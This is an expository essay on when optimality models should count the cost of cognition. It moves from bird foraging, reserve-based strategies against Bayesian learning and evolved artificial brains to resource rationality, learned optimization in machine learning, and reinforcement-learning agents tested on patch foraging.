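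When food is scarce, a bird has little energy to spare for precision. A bird that forages all the time with a 30 percent chance of finding food takes in 1.2 units per step and uses 1, leaving a surplus of 0.2. If a full set of active genes raises its metabolism by 10 percent, that uses half the surplus. About 80 percent of simulated birds with this increase died before the end of winter. At a 25 percent chance, food intake only just covers basic metabolism, and any active gene puts the bird in deficit.

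These birds always knew how much food there was, so the model includes a penalty for responding precisely to conditions but not for finding out what they are.

### Energy reserves in place of learning

*Trust your gut* (Higginson, Fawcett and colleagues, 2018) models animals that have to judge the food supply for themselves. Good and bad spells alternate, each lasting 100 time steps on average. At full effort, an animal has a 70 percent chance of finding food in each step of a good spell and a 30 percent chance in a bad one. It has to go 2,000 steps, or about 100 days of winter, without starving or being killed by a predator.

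One strategy is Bayesian learning, in which the animal estimates the probability that conditions are good and updates it after every success or failure. If good and bad spells seem equally likely at first, three failures in a row at full effort make a bad spell about 13 times as likely as a good one, because (0.7/0.3)³ is 12.7.

Another strategy responds only to the animal's energy reserves. Food items contain 5.5 units of energy on average, and the animal uses 1 unit per step. If it forages at 40 percent of full effort, it gains about 0.5 units per step in a good spell and loses about 0.3 in a bad one. Low reserves therefore suggest that conditions have recently been bad, so the animal doesn't need to remember its successes and failures.

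In most conditions, survival for both Bayesian learners and animals guided by their reserves was much less than 5 percent below that of an animal that always knew the current conditions. The two strategies differed by less than 1 percent in most conditions, and by only 0.04 percent with the standard settings. Learning had a clear advantage when spells lasted about 20 steps and food differed greatly between spells, because reserves then changed too slowly to track the conditions.

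Earlier models suggested that learning evolves when environments change at intermediate rates, but Higginson and colleagues expect better learning in animals whose environments change strongly and quickly. They note that the earlier models didn't include simpler ways of responding to change. An animal that already adjusts its behavior to its hunger gains less from learning than one that can perform only one fixed action.

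The researchers also tested animals in environments that changed faster or slower than those they were adapted to. There, an animal that always knew the current conditions could do worse than one that learned or used its reserves, because it misjudged how long those conditions would last. Animals that learned did better when spells were much shorter than expected, and animals that used their reserves did better when spells were much longer.

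The reserve rule is simple for the animal to follow, but the researchers used a demanding calculation to find the best response to each level of reserves. In nature, selection would have to tune that response over many generations. The researchers had no measurements of the burden either mechanism places on the animal, so they assumed that the burden of learning is twice as large. Changing that ratio did not alter the overall pattern of their results. But their conclusion that the reserve rule should usually evolve depends on learning being the greater burden, because if the burdens were equal, the learners would usually survive slightly better. They suggest testing which mechanism real animals use by manipulating hormones such as ghrelin and leptin, which help regulate feeding, separately from the animal's success in finding food.

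### Evolving artificial brains

A complex mechanism can be a disadvantage even if it uses no extra energy. In *Computational evolution of decision-making strategies* (2015), Kvam, Cesario and colleagues evolved artificial brains without penalizing size. Each brain had 16 on/off nodes connected by logic gates specified by an artificial genome. It received up to 100 pairs of binary digits and had to decide whether they came from a source that sent mostly 01 or one that sent mostly 10.

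In the easiest condition, each digit had its usual value 90 percent of the time. The pair 01 was then 81 times as likely to come from one source as from the other, so seeing it once was nearly enough to identify the source. In the hardest condition, each digit had its usual value only 60 percent of the time, and 01 was 2.25 times as likely to come from the first source. To be at least as confident, a brain would need to see six more pairs favoring one source than the other.

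The first generation had 25 to 30 connections per brain. After 10,000 generations, brains had 15 to 20 connections in easy conditions, 25 to 30 in moderately difficult ones, and about 35 in the most difficult ones, where the number still seemed to be rising. Brains in easy conditions relied mostly on the last few pairs they had received, while those in difficult conditions used a longer history and weighted it more evenly.

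Most populations achieved nearly perfect accuracy, but accuracy was only 82 percent in a difficult condition where brains could answer early. Waiting carried no penalty, and a brain that counted all 100 pairs would have been right more than 99 percent of the time even in the hardest condition. Selection had therefore failed to find a better strategy.

Kvam and colleagues suspect that brains shrank in easy conditions because larger ones are easier for mutations to damage. If each connection had a 0.5 percent chance of breaking when a brain reproduced, 93 percent of offspring with 15 connections would be intact, compared with 84 percent of those with 35. Brains might also have lost connections because they didn't need them. The experiment didn't separate these explanations.

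Each population faced only one level of difficulty, so the study doesn't show whether evolution would produce a brain that changes its method to suit the problem. Even the larger brains mostly accumulated evidence, which a simple counter can do without comparing the consequences of different actions.

### The best use of limited computation

Optimality models can treat thinking itself as costly. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths call this approach resource rationality. It asks which procedure *h* gives the highest value of

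*expected payoff of h − cost of computing h*.

Suppose a person chooses between two options by imagining how they will turn out. Each imagined outcome has an independent 70 percent chance of favoring the better option, and she goes with the majority of an odd number of them. She chooses correctly 70 percent of the time with one imagined outcome, 78 percent with three and 84 percent with five. If a correct choice earns 10 points and she loses 0.3 points for each outcome she imagines, she should stop at three, which earns 6.94 points on average, compared with 6.70 for one and 6.87 for five. She should imagine only one if a correct choice earns 2 points, and 21 if it earns 100.

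A rule of thumb can be the best procedure once we count the time and effort that thinking takes. A person need not calculate how much to think, since that calculation would also take time and effort. She might learn from experience how much thought to give different decisions, or selection might have shaped her habits.

Explaining behavior as optimal given a cost of computation has the same weakness that Pierce and Ollason saw in foraging theory. A researcher who can choose any cost can make almost any procedure look optimal. The explanation is testable only if the researcher measures the cost independently or uses the same cost to predict behavior in several tasks.

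A single rule may take few resources to build and maintain, but an animal may need many rules. According to Fawcett and colleagues, an Australian bird called the noisy miner searches for insects with rules based on movement but uses spatial memory to find nectar. Suppose that a specialized rule for each task takes 2 units of resources, while a general method takes 30 units plus 0.5 for each task. Specialized rules take fewer resources in total when there are fewer than 20 tasks, and the general method takes fewer when there are more than 20. The general method may also work in situations for which the animal has no rule, if the animal has enough information and time to use it.

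### When training produces an optimizer

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and four colleagues made a similar argument about machine learning in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Training adjusts a system until it performs well. They asked when training would produce a system that itself searches possible actions or plans for those that score best on an objective represented inside it.

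In their simplified model, training can provide a total amount of improvement *P*, and the system faces *N* kinds of task. If training spends *x* on a general optimizer and divides the rest equally among specialized rules, performance on each task is

*(P − x)/N + f(x)*,

where *f(x)* is what the general optimizer contributes to every task. Suppose that *P* is 100 and *f(x)* is *2√x*. With two kinds of task, the best plan spends only 4 on the optimizer and achieves 52, compared with 50 for specialized rules alone. With ten kinds, the best plan spends everything on the optimizer and achieves 20 instead of 10.

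Hubinger and colleagues also expected learned optimization to be more likely when training favors compact solutions, and less likely when it penalizes long computations. Their argument was theoretical, but researchers have since found some relevant evidence inside trained networks. In 2023 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues reported that small networks trained on simple prediction problems had learned to perform steps of gradient descent, a standard optimization method, as they processed their input. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues used the internal activity of the chess program Leela Chess Zero's network to predict the best move two turns ahead, and were right 92 percent of the time in a selected set of puzzles.

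In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues found that an agent trained on the puzzle game Sokoban formed internal plans, though its designers had not given it a model of the game. When they altered the activity that represented a plan, the agent's behavior changed accordingly. This is better evidence of internal optimization than a high score, because it comes from examining what the network computes. But an agent can look ahead along one line of play without comparing several, so evidence of foresight alone doesn't show that the agent does a full search.

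### Artificial agents trained to forage

Researchers have also trained artificial agents on patch foraging, where the marginal value theorem provides a benchmark. In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) put simulated agents in a three-dimensional world with two patches. The reward in each patch declined by about 1 percent per step, and the patch's color showed how much was left. Entering one patch restored the other. The agents learned by trial and error, without building an explicit model of the environment.

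The 12 trained agents stayed longer when the patches were farther apart, as animals do. On average they stayed 15.8 steps longer than the researchers' estimate of the optimum. But the training method counted future rewards for less than immediate ones, which lengthens the best stay because the rewards in the next patch are always some distance away. When the researchers accounted for this discounting, the agents stayed only 0.9 steps too long, which was not significantly different from zero.

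The estimate that agents stayed 15.8 steps too long is probably too low. The researchers set each agent's threshold for leaving at its own average reward rate, while the theorem uses the best achievable rate. An agent that earns less than the best rate therefore gets too low a threshold, which makes a long stay look closer to optimal. On average, the agents traveled for 57.7 steps between patches and left after 121.7. For that travel time, the best stay without discounting is about 91 steps. Staying 30 steps too long would reduce the reward rate by only about 2 percent, because the rate changes little near the optimum.

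The researchers then examined one agent's network. After the agent entered a patch, the activity of some units rose, and the agent left sooner when this activity rose faster. When the patches were farther apart, the activity had to rise further before the agent left. Neurons in monkeys show similar patterns during foraging, and an incremental rule with a threshold would also produce them. Wispinski and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove the agents accumulate evidence to decide when to leave.

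More recently, Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) compared agents with and without a learned world model, a network that predicts what an agent will see and earn after each action. In *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, they trained DreamerV2, which learns a world model, and PPO and R2D2, which don't. The agents foraged in a two-dimensional world with two patches 3 to 9 steps apart, where the best time to stay in a patch ranges from about 24 to 40 steps.

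DreamerV2's average stays were close to the optimum at all four distances, though usually slightly too long. PPO's stays were far from the optimum at every distance, and were longest at the distance where they should have been shortest. R2D2 didn't learn the task at all.

Fonseca and colleagues attribute DreamerV2's success entirely to its world model, but the programs differ in many other ways. The researchers tuned none of them for the task, trained each only three times, and didn't test DreamerV2 without its world model. The agents in the earlier study foraged well without a world model, but they trained for about 120 million steps, compared with 1.5 million in Fonseca's study. Although the tasks were not identical, the comparison suggests that a world model may help an agent learn faster without being necessary for good foraging.

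DreamerV2 also uses its world model mainly during training, when it imagines sequences of 15 steps and adjusts its policy to earn more reward in them. When it acts, a trained network chooses the action directly, without simulating the alternatives. Fonseca and colleagues extended the imagined sequences to 50 steps and found that they correctly showed a patch darkening as it ran out. The agent can therefore predict what will happen if it stays, but this doesn't show that it uses those predictions when it decides to leave.

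Neither study tested the agents in conditions that would distinguish a planner from a well-trained rule follower. The earlier agents faced distances within the range they had trained on, and DreamerV2 was tested on the same four maps it had trained on. Researchers could test for planning by changing how fast the patches run out and updating an agent's world model without retraining its policy. An agent that used its predictions to decide when to leave would immediately change how long it stayed in each patch, while one that had only learned a policy would stay as long as before.
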